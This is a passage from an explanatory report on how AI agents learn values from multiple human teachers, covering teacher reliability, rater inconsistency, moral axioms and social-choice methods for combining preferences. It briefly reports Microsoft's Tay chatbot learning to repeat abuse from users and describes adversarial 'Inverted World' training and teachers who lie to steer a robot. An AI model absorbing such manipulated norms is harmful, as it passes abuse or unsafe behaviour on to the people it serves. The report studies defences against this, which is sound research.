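Jones and Schroeter (2016), in *Moral Expertise*, argue that the usual arguments against moral deference fail, and that they look stronger than they are because they focus on overall verdicts about what is right. This suggests that the robot could rely on the nurse about what frightens small children and on the father about what his son has been through, without treating either as an authority on everything the household ought to do. Cholbi also allows that a person's moral expertise may cover only one area, such as war or corporate accounting.

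### Who teaches deployed language models?

Companies that deploy language models combine several kinds of teacher and keep the final decision for themselves. A small group writes the principles. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude names Amanda Askell as its primary author and credits Joe Carlsmith with writing significant parts. Both trained as philosophers and work for the company. Anthropic says it also asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback. The models' approval is weak evidence by Goldman's test, because they learned their values from the same company.

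Paid raters make many of the comparisons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) says the company uses data-work platforms to engage workers who choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The card describes standards for the workers' pay and conditions, but assessing their moral judgement would require other evidence, such as how they answer easy cases or whether the order of the options changes their choices.

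The public has had a smaller part. In *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI reported asking more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants. The answers largely matched the document, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of the differences. The participants could therefore influence the principles, but they couldn't impose changes that the company didn't want.

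In October 2025 OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, with eight members who mostly study mental health, young people or technology. The council advises on what healthy interactions with AI should look like, but OpenAI says it remains responsible for the decisions.

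## How can the agent work out which teacher to trust?

Even if a company chooses its teachers carefully, some will be right more often than others. The agent has to decide which teachers to ask and how much each answer should change its beliefs.

In Cake or Death, Abel and colleagues assumed that the companion is never wrong. The following extension isn't in their paper. Suppose the companion names the right option with probability q, whichever option that is, and the agent still gives cake and death a probability of 0.5 each. If the agent asks and obeys, it earns a reward only when the companion is right, so this plan is worth

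0.5 × q × 1 + 0.5 × q × 3 = 2q

Killing at once is still worth 1.5, so obeying is the better plan only if q is above 3/4. With q at 0.7, hearing "cake" raises the agent's probability for cake to 0.7. Baking is then worth 0.7 and killing is worth 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the agent kills anyway. The answer has changed its belief but not what it does, and asking is worth 1.5, the same as not asking. (If q is below 1/4, the companion becomes useful again, because the agent can do the opposite of what he says.)

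An answer that is worthless alone can still have value when combined with another. If two companions with q at 0.7 judge independently and both say "cake", the probability of cake rises to about 0.84 and the agent bakes. Consulting both is worth 1.61.

The cut-off of 3/4 also depends on the rewards. If the agent loses 3 for killing three people wrongly, as in van Otterlo's version, its best choice without asking is worth 0.5, while asking a single companion with q at 0.7 is worth 0.95. A teacher who isn't worth asking when mistakes carry no penalty may be well worth asking when the penalty is large. The agent therefore needs to estimate how often each teacher is right, not just rank them.

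### Estimating a teacher's reliability

The simplest method is to mix in test cases with known answers and count how many the teacher gets right. The count can be misleading if there are few cases. A teacher who gets 18 out of 20 right has an estimated reliability of 0.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.97, which extends below the 3/4 cut-off. Somebody also has to supply the correct answers, which brings back the credentials problem.

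A second method needs no correct answers, only several teachers who have judged the same cases. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published it in 1979 for situations such as several clinicians questioning the same patient. In outline it works as follows:

1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Score each teacher by how often she matches the current answers.
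3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to teachers with higher scores.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose a nurse, a father and a salesman watch 100 recordings of the robot and call each one acceptable or unacceptable.

| Verdicts | Recordings |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 44 |
| Only the salesman disagrees | 30 |
| Only the father disagrees | 14 |
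| Only the nurse disagrees | 12 |

The nurse matches the majority on 88 recordings, the father on 86 and the salesman on 70. If acceptable and unacceptable recordings are assumed to be equally common, the estimates settle after many repetitions at 0.9 for the nurse, 0.8 for the father and 0.6 for the salesman. These values reproduce the table exactly if the three make their mistakes independently. For example, the nurse and the father would agree 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, as they do.

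The estimates also change some of the verdicts. The nurse's opinion multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, while the father's and the salesman's together multiply them by 4 × 1.5 = 6. On the 12 recordings where she disagrees with both of them, she is therefore right with probability 0.6, although a simple vote would go against her.

The full method gives each teacher a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. This would help with an anxious grandmother who objects to every dangerous pass and half of the safe ones. Her "acceptable" is strong evidence that a pass was safe, but her "unacceptable" is much weaker evidence that it was dangerous.

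A second explanation fits the table equally well. The nurse could be right 10% of the time, the father 20% and the salesman 40%, with every correct answer reversed. The method avoids this explanation by starting from the majority verdict, which assumes that the majority is usually right. If most of a town is wrong about how to treat children, the method will rate the few people who are right as the worst teachers.

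A third method fits a reliability parameter, β, to each teacher's comparisons. The choice formula from the first section can be rearranged as

β × difference in reward = ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is how often the teacher picks the better option. Suppose two teachers compare the same two recordings many times. One picks the better recording 62% of the time, which gives 0.49, and the other 95% of the time, which gives 2.94. The difference in reward is the same for both, so the second teacher's β is six times as high, even if nobody knows what the difference is.

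Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, tested this procedure on two simulated teachers with β at 0.01 and 1. They scaled the estimates so that the larger was 1, and found a mean squared error of 0.061 over 100 simulations. They call this accurate, but it corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25 on that scale. The procedure also requires the designer to know which option is better, and it assumes that both teachers see the same difference between the options. A teacher who thinks the two routes are almost equally good will often switch between them, and the formula will count this as carelessness.

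### Which teacher should the agent ask?

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a less reliable teacher is often more informative. Once the agent has a β for each teacher, it should therefore not always ask the one with the highest β.

Suppose the robot already knows that going round the child is better than squeezing past, but not whether it is better by 1 or by 3. A perfectly reliable teacher would choose going round every time either way, so her choices would not help the robot tell which difference is right. A teacher with β = 1 would choose it about 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and about 95% of the time if it is 3. The robot can therefore estimate the difference from how often she gets it wrong. If it starts out considering both differences equally likely, a single choice of squeezing past lowers the probability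 of the larger one from 0.5 to 0.15.

The robot needs to know how much worse squeezing past is so that it can weigh the ethical reward against its task. If a teacher reveals only that squeezing past is worse, the robot can't tell whether the penalty should be large enough to keep it out of the corridor.

Barnett and colleagues turned this into an algorithm. At each step, the agent draws two items at random for comparison. For every available teacher, it calculates how accurate its belief about the reward function would be, on average, after hearing that teacher's answer. It asks the teacher whose answer is expected to make the belief most accurate, then updates the belief by Bayes' rule. They prove that the belief converges on the true reward function as the number of questions grows, provided that every teacher's β is positive and finite.

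They tested the algorithm on a simulated restaurant recommender, which had to learn how much weight to give cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness. It could ask 21 simulated teachers, with β spaced evenly from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, the algorithm learned the weights more accurately than agents that always asked the most reliable teacher, chose teachers at random or always asked a teacher with β = 1. The most informative β fell as learning went on. Reliable teachers were most useful at first, when the agent was finding out which options were better, and noisier ones later, when it was finding out by how much.

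This advantage depends on the teacher making more mistakes when two options are close in value, as the formula assumes. If a teacher presses the wrong button one time in ten regardless of the options, her mistakes reveal nothing about how much the options differ in value, and an agent that uses the formula will draw false conclusions from them. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out systematic biases and that they assumed the agent knows each teacher's β in advance. They also assumed that all the teachers share one reward function, which is implausible for matters of taste such as spicy food.

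### The Hidden Utility Bandit

The agent in Barnett's algorithm only learns, but a working agent also has to decide when to stop asking questions and act, as in the POMDP of Abel and colleagues. Freedman's team extended that kind of planning to several teachers in a model called the Hidden Utility Bandit. It is named after the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them.

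The model consists of items, arms and teachers. Each item has a utility that the agent can't see. Each arm produces items at random with its own probabilities, which the agent doesn't know either. Each teacher has a known β and a cost per question. At every step the agent either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees which item comes out and receives the item's utility, but doesn't learn how large that utility was. If it asks a teacher, it incurs the cost and is told which of two randomly chosen items the teacher prefers. The agent aims to maximise the discounted total of utility, minus the costs.

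In the first test, the agent recommends conferences to a doctoral student who wants relevant papers. The items are types of paper, the arms are conferences and the teachers are professors. In the example below, application papers have a relevance of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. The last column, added for this report, shows what would happen if application papers had a relevance of only 6.

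| Conference | Application | Benchmark | Theory | Average relevance | Average if application = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The order of the three types is the same in both cases, but the best conference changes from ICLR to ICML. The agent therefore has to learn how much better application papers are.

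Freedman and colleagues convert the problem into a POMDP in which the hidden state consists of the utilities and the arms' probabilities. Their algorithm, Active Teacher Selection, solves this POMDP approximately. It samples many possible hidden states from the agent's current belief, simulates what could follow from each available action and picks the action with the best average result. The agent therefore decides whether to ask a teacher, which teacher to ask and which arm to pull in the same calculation.

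The researchers ran the algorithm on 20 versions of the conference problem, for 1,000 steps each. They compared it mainly with agents that gathered feedback for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning, as most RLHF systems do. Active Teacher Selection earned the highest average discounted reward and learned the utilities most accurately. Two of the other agents found the best conference about as often but earned less reward. When the algorithm could choose only when to ask, and the professor was picked at random, it typically failed to find the best conference.

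These results are probably better evidence that the agent can avoid bad teachers than that it can learn from their mistakes. The three professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The second would prefer application papers to benchmark papers 50.75% of the time if application papers scored 8, and 50.25% of the time if they scored 6. The agent would need about 40,000 comparisons to tell which score was right. The comparison with the other agents is also less fair than it looks, because the researchers made those agents learn from the second professor, whose answers were almost random.

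In the second test, the arms are two COVID-19 vaccines and no vaccine, the items are patients' symptoms, and the "teachers" are a symptom survey (about $1.20), an antigen test (about $42) and a PCR test (about $62). Active Teacher Selection identified the better vaccine while paying for few tests. An agent that never tested anyone earned slightly more because it had no testing costs, but it never learned which vaccine was better. The agents with a fixed learning period identified the better vaccine but paid for too many tests.

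The model assumes that all human teachers share one utility function and differ only in how accurately they report it. When two teachers disagree, one of them must be wrong, as with two conflicting tests for the same virus. Freedman and colleagues state this assumption openly and leave the problem of combining different values to social choice theory. They also report that people disagreed with each other 23% to 37% of the time in three well-known RLHF projects, which treated all feedback as coming from one teacher. Under the shared-utility assumption, all of that disagreement would count as error.

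### When a sincere dissenter looks unreliable

Suppose the woman on the sofa and two of her friends usually prefer the robot to squeeze past the toddler, while the child's father chooses going round 95% of the time. An agent that assumes everyone shares one reward function concludes from the majority that squeezing past is better, say by a reward of 1. By that standard, the father picks the better option only 5% of the time, so his fitted β is ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.9.

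Engineers usually don't allow β to be negative, so the father gets a β of 0, the same as someone who answers at random. An agent that chooses its teachers by β then has no reason to ask him again, so he has no chance to correct the estimate. Allowing negative values is worse, because the agent then treats him as someone who reliably picks the wrong answer. Each time he objects to squeezing past, the agent becomes more confident that squeezing past is right.

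Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could vary with teachers' seniority, education or cultural background, and that a biased estimate would lead the agent to consult some groups too rarely. They suggest auditing the estimates and adding fairness constraints on how often the agent asks each group. But guaranteeing the father a share of the questions wouldn't help him much if the agent still gave his answers no weight.

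Shared bias causes the opposite error. If the father in the Dawid–Skene example repeated the nurse's answers, the two would agree on every recording. The method would rate both as perfect, although the nurse is wrong on one recording in ten. The same thing happens if two teachers have never met but grew up with the same prejudice. The method assumes that people make mistakes independently, so it cannot represent a mistake they share.

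### Comparing teachers with themselves

The agent can separate error from sincere disagreement by asking a teacher the same question twice, far enough apart that she doesn't remember her first answer. A father who chooses to go round 95% of the time will give the same answer twice about 90% of the time. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will do so half the time. The agent can compare the answers without knowing which is right.

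| Agrees with own earlier answers | Agrees with other teachers | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Usually | Usually | Reliable, or shares the others' bias |
| Usually | Rarely | Sincerely disagrees, or consistently misunderstands the question |
| Rarely | Rarely | Careless, or has no settled view |

In real data, many teachers don't agree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should check whether an answer expresses a preference at all before they decide how to combine it with other answers. They divide answers into four types:

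- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view and answers because the task requires it.
- Someone who builds an answer on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind, expresses a constructed preference.
- A measurement artifact results from a fault in the task or from careless reading.
- A genuine preference reflects values or tastes that the person actually holds.

To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether a person's answers stay the same over time, under different wordings, in a different order and across questions about the same value. They applied the first two checks to existing data. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, they found 44 cases where someone had rated an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three separate times, giving it 10, 50 and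 100. They classed 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences.

These percentages describe only the contradictory ratings. They also depend on the researchers' judgement about whether a reply contained anything people could have a view about. The paper reports that all the contradictions about generic content were non-attitudes, but this follows largely from how it defines a non-attitude.

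The second dataset, PluriHarms, is closer to ethics, because people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100. In 16.7% of cases where two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

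Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests, and the more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points higher for harm than the other half. Inconsistency therefore doesn't simply average out as noise, but this doesn't show that the consistent raters judged better. Someone who scores almost everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so the filter may partly select the strictest people. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering would produce better reward models. They also found that age, politics and other traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a designer can't avoid it by recruiting a different kind of person.

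A teacher who answers consistently can still mislead the agent. The paper's example is the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each rater is consistent, but they seem to disagree about the chatbot because they are answering different questions. The father and the nurse might disagree about whether the robot passed "too close" because he is thinking about fright and she about collisions. Asking them what they meant might reveal this, but repeating the question wouldn't.

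If two teachers disagree only because they have different beliefs about the robot's abilities, showing both of them the same sample of its behaviour may resolve the disagreement. None of these checks catches a teacher who deliberately exaggerates to gain influence, since he can exaggerate consistently.

Checks like these take time, so it would help to know in advance which cases need them. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, trained language models to predict when people would disagree about the values behind an argument. In one such disagreement, one reader linked the claim that a multi-party system would bring in fresh ideas to concern for all people, and another linked it to achievement and personal security.

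Homayounirad and colleagues tried two approaches, and scored each from 0 to 1 on how completely and accurately it flagged disagreement. Predicting each person's answer and then comparing the predictions scored at most 0.36, below the 0.51 for random guessing. Predicting disagreement directly scored up to 0.80. An agent could use such a model to decide when one teacher isn't enough. But the researchers counted an argument as subjective whenever at least one annotator gave a different answer, even if that person had just misread it. Somebody still has to find out why people disagree in the cases the model identifies.

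### Moral axioms as a check on bad teachers

None of these methods protects an agent whose teachers are consistent and agree with one another but are badly wrong. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was repeating abuse within hours. Olson argues that an agent that learns its norms only from other people will learn good ones only if it is lucky in its teachers. He proposes giving it some moral axioms, basic principles that teaching cannot override.

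The design relies on a distinction between morality and convention. A community sets its own conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, so the agent should learn them from people. Moral norms, such as not hitting others, don't depend on what anyone says.

Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, built an agent that gives moral axioms priority over what its teachers say. Four of the axioms forbid harming someone, treating people unfairly, hindering their freedom and hindering their access to resources, and a fifth requires helping people. When someone asks the agent about an act, it first tries to derive a verdict from the axioms and its background knowledge. For example, its background knowledge includes the fact that kicking a dog harms the dog, so the agent concludes that kicking dogs is forbidden, however many people have told it otherwise.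 If the axioms give no verdict, it accepts what its teachers say.

To test the agent, the researchers took 133 descriptions of bad behaviour from studies of moral development and reversed the lesson in each. In this "Inverted World", the teachers say people ought to hit each other and eat with their fingers. The researchers then asked the agent about the 109 distinct norms, with and without the axioms.

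| Type of norm | Agent without axioms | Agent with axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral norms that follow from a prohibition | 0 of 27 correct | 27 of 27 correct |
| Moral norms that follow from the duty to help | 0 of 7 correct | 1 of 7 correct |
| Conventions of the Inverted World | 75 of 75 learned | 74 of 75 learned |

The agent did badly on the duty to help because prohibitions extend to specific acts in a way that duties don't. If harming people is forbidden and kicking them is a way of harming them, then kicking them is forbidden. But if helping people is required and sharing is one way of helping them, it doesn't follow that sharing is required, because the agent could help in some other way. The axioms can therefore stop a bad teacher from training the agent to harm people, but they do much less to stop him from training it not to help them.

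The agent's perfect score on prohibitions shows that the mechanism works when the axioms match the labels, but not that the axioms correctly distinguish moral norms from conventional ones. Where the original studies differed on whether a norm was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus changed the label to fit their axioms. They also added missing concepts to the agent's background knowledge by hand when an axiom needed them.

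The results for conventions do support the idea that a teacher can be reliable on some subjects and not others. Every teacher in the Inverted World was wrong about hitting people, yet the agent could still learn the local table manners from them. A single reliability score per teacher would hide this difference, and Barnett and colleagues suggest letting β vary with the situation to reflect what each teacher knows about.

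The axioms also don't protect the agent from teachers who lie about facts. Someone who wanted the robot to squeeze past the toddler could tell it that small children enjoy being startled, rather than try to persuade it that harm is acceptable. The more abstract an axiom is, the more its effect depends on background knowledge of this kind, which the agent has to acquire.

Olson acknowledges an objection to his own proposal, that fixing the axioms in advance may simply give the people who choose and encode them a higher status than the agent's other teachers. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on any one society's outlook, but he doesn't claim to have answered the objection.

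There was only one convention that the agent did not learn. It connected talking back to a teacher with harm, so it treated a breach of classroom manners as a moral wrong. In the Inverted World this made it ignore one more bad lesson, but in an ordinary classroom it would also ignore a teacher who wanted her pupils to argue with her, and nothing she said could correct it.

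## What happens when disagreeing teachers are combined into one reward function?

If the woman on the sofa scores squeezing past the toddler at −2 and the toddler's father scores it at −50, a single reward function can still give it only one score. A designer can average the two, but whether the average is a good score depends on why the teachers disagree.

### Slips, facts, context and values

Teachers sometimes disagree because one of them makes a mistake, such as pressing the wrong button or losing attention halfway through a recording. If five teachers judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Similarly, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks options by their average value if people's deviations from that average are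 random and follow the same pattern for every option.

Teachers may also disagree about facts. Suppose both adults score a fall at −50, but the woman knows that one pass in 50 causes a fall, while the father thinks it is one in ten. She expects a loss of 1 per pass and he expects a loss of 5. The average is 3, which is just enough to send the robot through the dining room, although both adults would accept the corridor if the father knew the true rate. Averaging many estimates can help when people's errors are independent, but here showing the father the robot's recent record would correct his error, while averaging only reduces its effect.

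In other cases the teachers are judging different situations, but the reward model's input doesn't include the difference. If the father watched the robot carrying scissors and the woman watched it carrying slippers, an average would be too careless with scissors and too cautious with slippers. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information hidden context. They tested reward models trained on chatbot comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The test prompts were designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both sets. However, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful reply. The remedy is to include in the reward model's input which question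 each rater was answering.

Finally, two people can know the same facts, watch the same recording and still disagree, because one of them gives more weight to a child's fright. Averaging their judgments produces a compromise that somebody has to defend as fair, since there is no error to remove. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, point out that the usual way of fitting a reward model belongs to a tradition that treats people as noisy observers of one truth, which is a poor description of people with different values.

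### Putting one person in charge

Seth Baum argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who wants a machine to follow society's ethical views has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. He thinks designers must make these decisions at the start, because society has no single view.

Abel and colleagues suggest using one responsible teacher, which settles whose judgments count, so there are no conflicting judgments to combine. This suits decisions that affect only the teacher, but nobody else can correct her. The robot can catch her slips by asking again, but her consistent mistakes become part of the reward function.

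Having one teacher per robot also turns some disagreements between teachers into conflicts between robots. The father could buy his own robot and teach it to block the corridor whenever hers approaches. Abel and colleagues list conflict between agents with different aims as a separate open problem, and robots with one teacher each would have more such conflicts.

Being responsible for a robot also doesn't require sole control of what it learns. A head teacher is responsible for what happens in her school, although she has to consult parents and follow rules she didn't write. The designer could make the woman responsible for her robot and still give the father's objections some weight. That would keep the main advantage of having a single teacher, but the designer would again have to decide how much weight to give them.

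### Adding up everyone's preferences

Abel and colleagues also suggested maximising some combination of people's preferences. The obvious combination is a sum, but adding reward functions requires a common unit, and they have no built-in one. Suppose the woman's function assigns 2 to squeezing past and 0 to going round, while the father's assigns 0 to squeezing past and 1 to going round. The sum favours squeezing past, by 2 to 1. Multiplying the father's scores by 3 leaves his best policy unchanged, but the sum then favours going round, by 3 to 2.

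A designer could rescale everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1. This gives each person equal influence, but it treats the woman's mild impatience as equal to the father's fear for his son. The designer could instead assume that all teachers have the same reliability parameter, β, and interpret greater consistency as a stronger preference, but a more consistent teacher may just be paying more attention.

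People do compare strengths of preference in ordinary life. If one child has broken a leg and another has lost a pencil, their parent knows whom to help first. Rough comparisons like this may be enough for many decisions, but they require knowledge of people's lives that a record of choices between two videos doesn't contain.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each loses 1 unit of value from seeing the information. If each of the other students gains 20, the average value of showing it is 3.2. If each gains only 2, the average is −0.4. In both cases, 80% of users prefer not to see the information and 20% prefer to see it,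 so whether the chatbot should mention the grant cannot be determined from such comparisons, however many are collected. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this is a general limit on learning average value from pooled comparisons.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report how large the resulting loss can be. They assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that teachers choose according to the formula from the first section. When β is large, the best option can have roughly β times the average reward of the option that standard training favours, or more. This is a worst case, but no rule that gets a single comparison from each teacher can guarantee a ratio much lower than β/2. The worst case is worse with more reliable teachers because their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer one option to another.

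Asking each person more than one question helps distinguish indifference from disagreement. If a hundred people make one choice each and split 50–50, they may all be indifferent, or they may form two groups with opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell the two cases apart, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured.

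A designer who can measure how strong each teacher's preferences are still has to decide what to add up. The father's preference combines what would happen to his son with his own opinion of how robots should behave. The designer could add up only harms and benefits, which would give the child's fright a fixed weight. Adding up convictions would give extra weight to whoever holds an opinion most strongly.

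### How a reward model counts votes

Most developers never choose a rule for combining teachers. They pool all the comparisons and fit one reward model, which according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) amounts to adopting a collective decision rule without saying so. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify the rule as the Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the other options, averaged over those options.

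Training adjusts the rewards until each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate. An option with a higher reward always has a higher predicted win rate, so the final rewards rank the options by their actual win rates. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give every option any score.

Suppose 100 teachers rank three ways of dealing with the toddler: squeezing past (A), crawling past (B) and going round (C). Of these, 55 teachers care most about speed and rank them A, B, C. The other 45 worry about the child but don't want to wait for the dining room, so they rank them B, C, A. An option gets 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. The last column gives the rewards that standard training would produce if every pair appeared equally often, with A's reward set to 0.

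| Option | Majority contests | Borda score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: squeeze past | Beats B 55–45 and C 55–45 | 110 | 0 |
| B: crawl past | Beats C 100–0, loses to A | 145 | 0.53 |
| C: go round | Loses both | 45 | −0.99 |

A beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote, but B gets the highest reward. The reward model predicts that teachers will prefer B to A about 63% of the time, although only 45% of them do.

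B may well be the better choice. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 people rank A last, and Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broadly acceptable options over divisive ones. It is less reassuring that B's win depends on how often the robot was recorded going round through the dining room (C), since all 100 teachers would rather it crawled past (B). If the designer leaves C out of the recordings, A beats B by 55 to 45 and gets the higher reward. B comes first only if C makes up more than a tenth of the recordings.

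Near-copies cause the same problem, because ten almost identical recordings of one option count as ten opponents for every other option. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to options with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide how similar two options must be to count as close.

Many developers also replace the raters' votes on each pair with a single majority label before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so the robot squeezes past the child, which it would not have done if trained on the individual votes.

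### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of this kind has a serious flaw. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two teachers, and a rule has to turn any possible set of individual rankings into one collective ranking. No such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
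- **Independence.** The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- **No dictator.** There is no single person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else thinks.

A reward function ranks all the options it scores, so the theorem applies to any reward function that a designer builds from people's rankings alone. The Borda count violates independence, since removing C reversed the order of A and B. Relying on one teacher satisfies unanimity and independence but makes her the dictator. Majority voting on each pair of options satisfies all three conditions but doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose one teacher ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, because she would rather the robot went round but wants it to pass quickly if it does pass. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

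Under the theorem, some rules can still be better than others, and a group can still make a sensible decision. Majority voting works whenever people's rankings have enough in common. Here, the options run from fastest to gentlest. If everyone had a favourite point on that scale and liked options less the further they were from it, majority preferences couldn't form a cycle. Only the third teacher breaks this pattern, because she prefers both extremes to the middle.

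Arrow's conditions also exclude information about strength of preference. A designer who can compare strengths between people may escape the theorem by adding them up, but then faces the measurement problems above. A designer can also keep several reward functions instead of a single ranking, or reject the independence condition. The 45 teachers who put C between B and A may be showing that they dislike A a lot, in which case their opinion of C is relevant to the choice between A and B.

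### When a unanimous preference loses

The unrestricted reward model in the Borda result at least respects unanimity. Real reward models have to score behaviour that no teacher has seen, so they calculate scores from features of the behaviour. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. They test it against two axioms, or conditions that a good rule should meet. Pareto optimality is their name for unanimity. Pairwise majority consistency requires the learned reward to reproduce the majority's preferences whenever those preferences form a ranking that some set of weights can produce.

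They prove that the standard training method and a broad family of similar methods violate both axioms. The proof's construction can be illustrated with a robot whose behaviour has two features, speed and quietness. Most teachers value the two equally. The rest dislike speed and don't care about noise. All the teachers compare three behaviours with speed and quietness scores of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), which the two groups rank in opposite orders. Every pair therefore gets the same split of votes, and training fits those votes best when the three rewards are evenly spaced. Rewarding only speed achieves this, so quietness gets a weight of zero.

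Now suppose that each behaviour has a nearly identical twin. The slowest behaviour's twin is 0.01 slower but 0.02 quieter. Both groups prefer this twin to the original, one because it is quieter and the other because it is slower. The reward model gives the twin a lower score, because it is slower and the weight on quietness is still close to zero. The comparison between the two barely affects training, because the larger differences that people disagree about dominate it.

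A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, even with only three voters, or a simple neural network of any fixed width above one. They show that unanimity holds for weighted sums in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the two options in a pair are always the same distance apart. Majority consistency can fail even in that setting. Their results suggest that which pairs teachers see matters as much as the training method.

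Ge and colleagues instead propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the options that some set of weights could put there and chooses the one that wins the most majority contests. It never ranks an option above one that everybody prefers. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, allow small corrections to individual scores where no set of weights can meet the axioms. These corrections can't be extended to new behaviour, so the researchers also train the weights to require as few corrections as possible. On one dataset of real preferences, the resulting weights violated the axioms 16.12% less often than weights from standard training.

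These results mostly show what can happen, and Ge and colleagues say they weren't trying to outperform existing systems. Complete agreement is rare among large groups of teachers. Meeting the axioms also wouldn't protect a minority. In the corridor, a rule with majority consistency has to pick A if it can, even though 45 of the 100 teachers like A least.

### Protecting the worst-served group

The max-min rule chooses the policy under which the worst-served group does as well as possible. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to language models. Its algorithm sorts teachers into groups whose choices are compatible and trains a reward model for each group. At each step, it trains the agent on the reward model of the group currently doing worst.

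In a small test, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews that were too long, while the max-min model wrote reviews that were positive and short. In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different tastes. A single reward model predicted one group's choices 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% of the time when the other group was ten times larger.

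Chakraborty and colleagues then measured how often each group preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original model. With a single reward and a ten-to-one majority, the minority's rate was 45% to 46% on three datasets. With max-min it was 56% to 60%, and the majority lost at most about one percentage point compared with the best single-reward model. However, each test used only 50 prompts. A review can also easily be both positive and short, so the experiments don't show what happens when one group can gain only if another loses.

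In that case, the max-min rule can cause very large losses. Suppose one policy gives 99 people a score of 10 each and one person a score of 1, while another gives everybody 2. The rule picks the second policy, and 99 people lose 8 points each so that one person can gain 1. A designer might accept this if a score of 1 means a serious injury, but probably not if it means a longer wait for a pair of glasses.

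Applying the rule also requires identifying who is worst off, which again means comparing people. Someone who gives every behaviour a low score, sincerely or not, will seem worst off and so control what the agent learns. The rule also takes no account of why a group is dissatisfied. If one teacher enjoys seeing children frightened, he is the person worst served by a robot that never frightens anybody, so the rule gives his preference priority.

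### Minority views that disappear from the data

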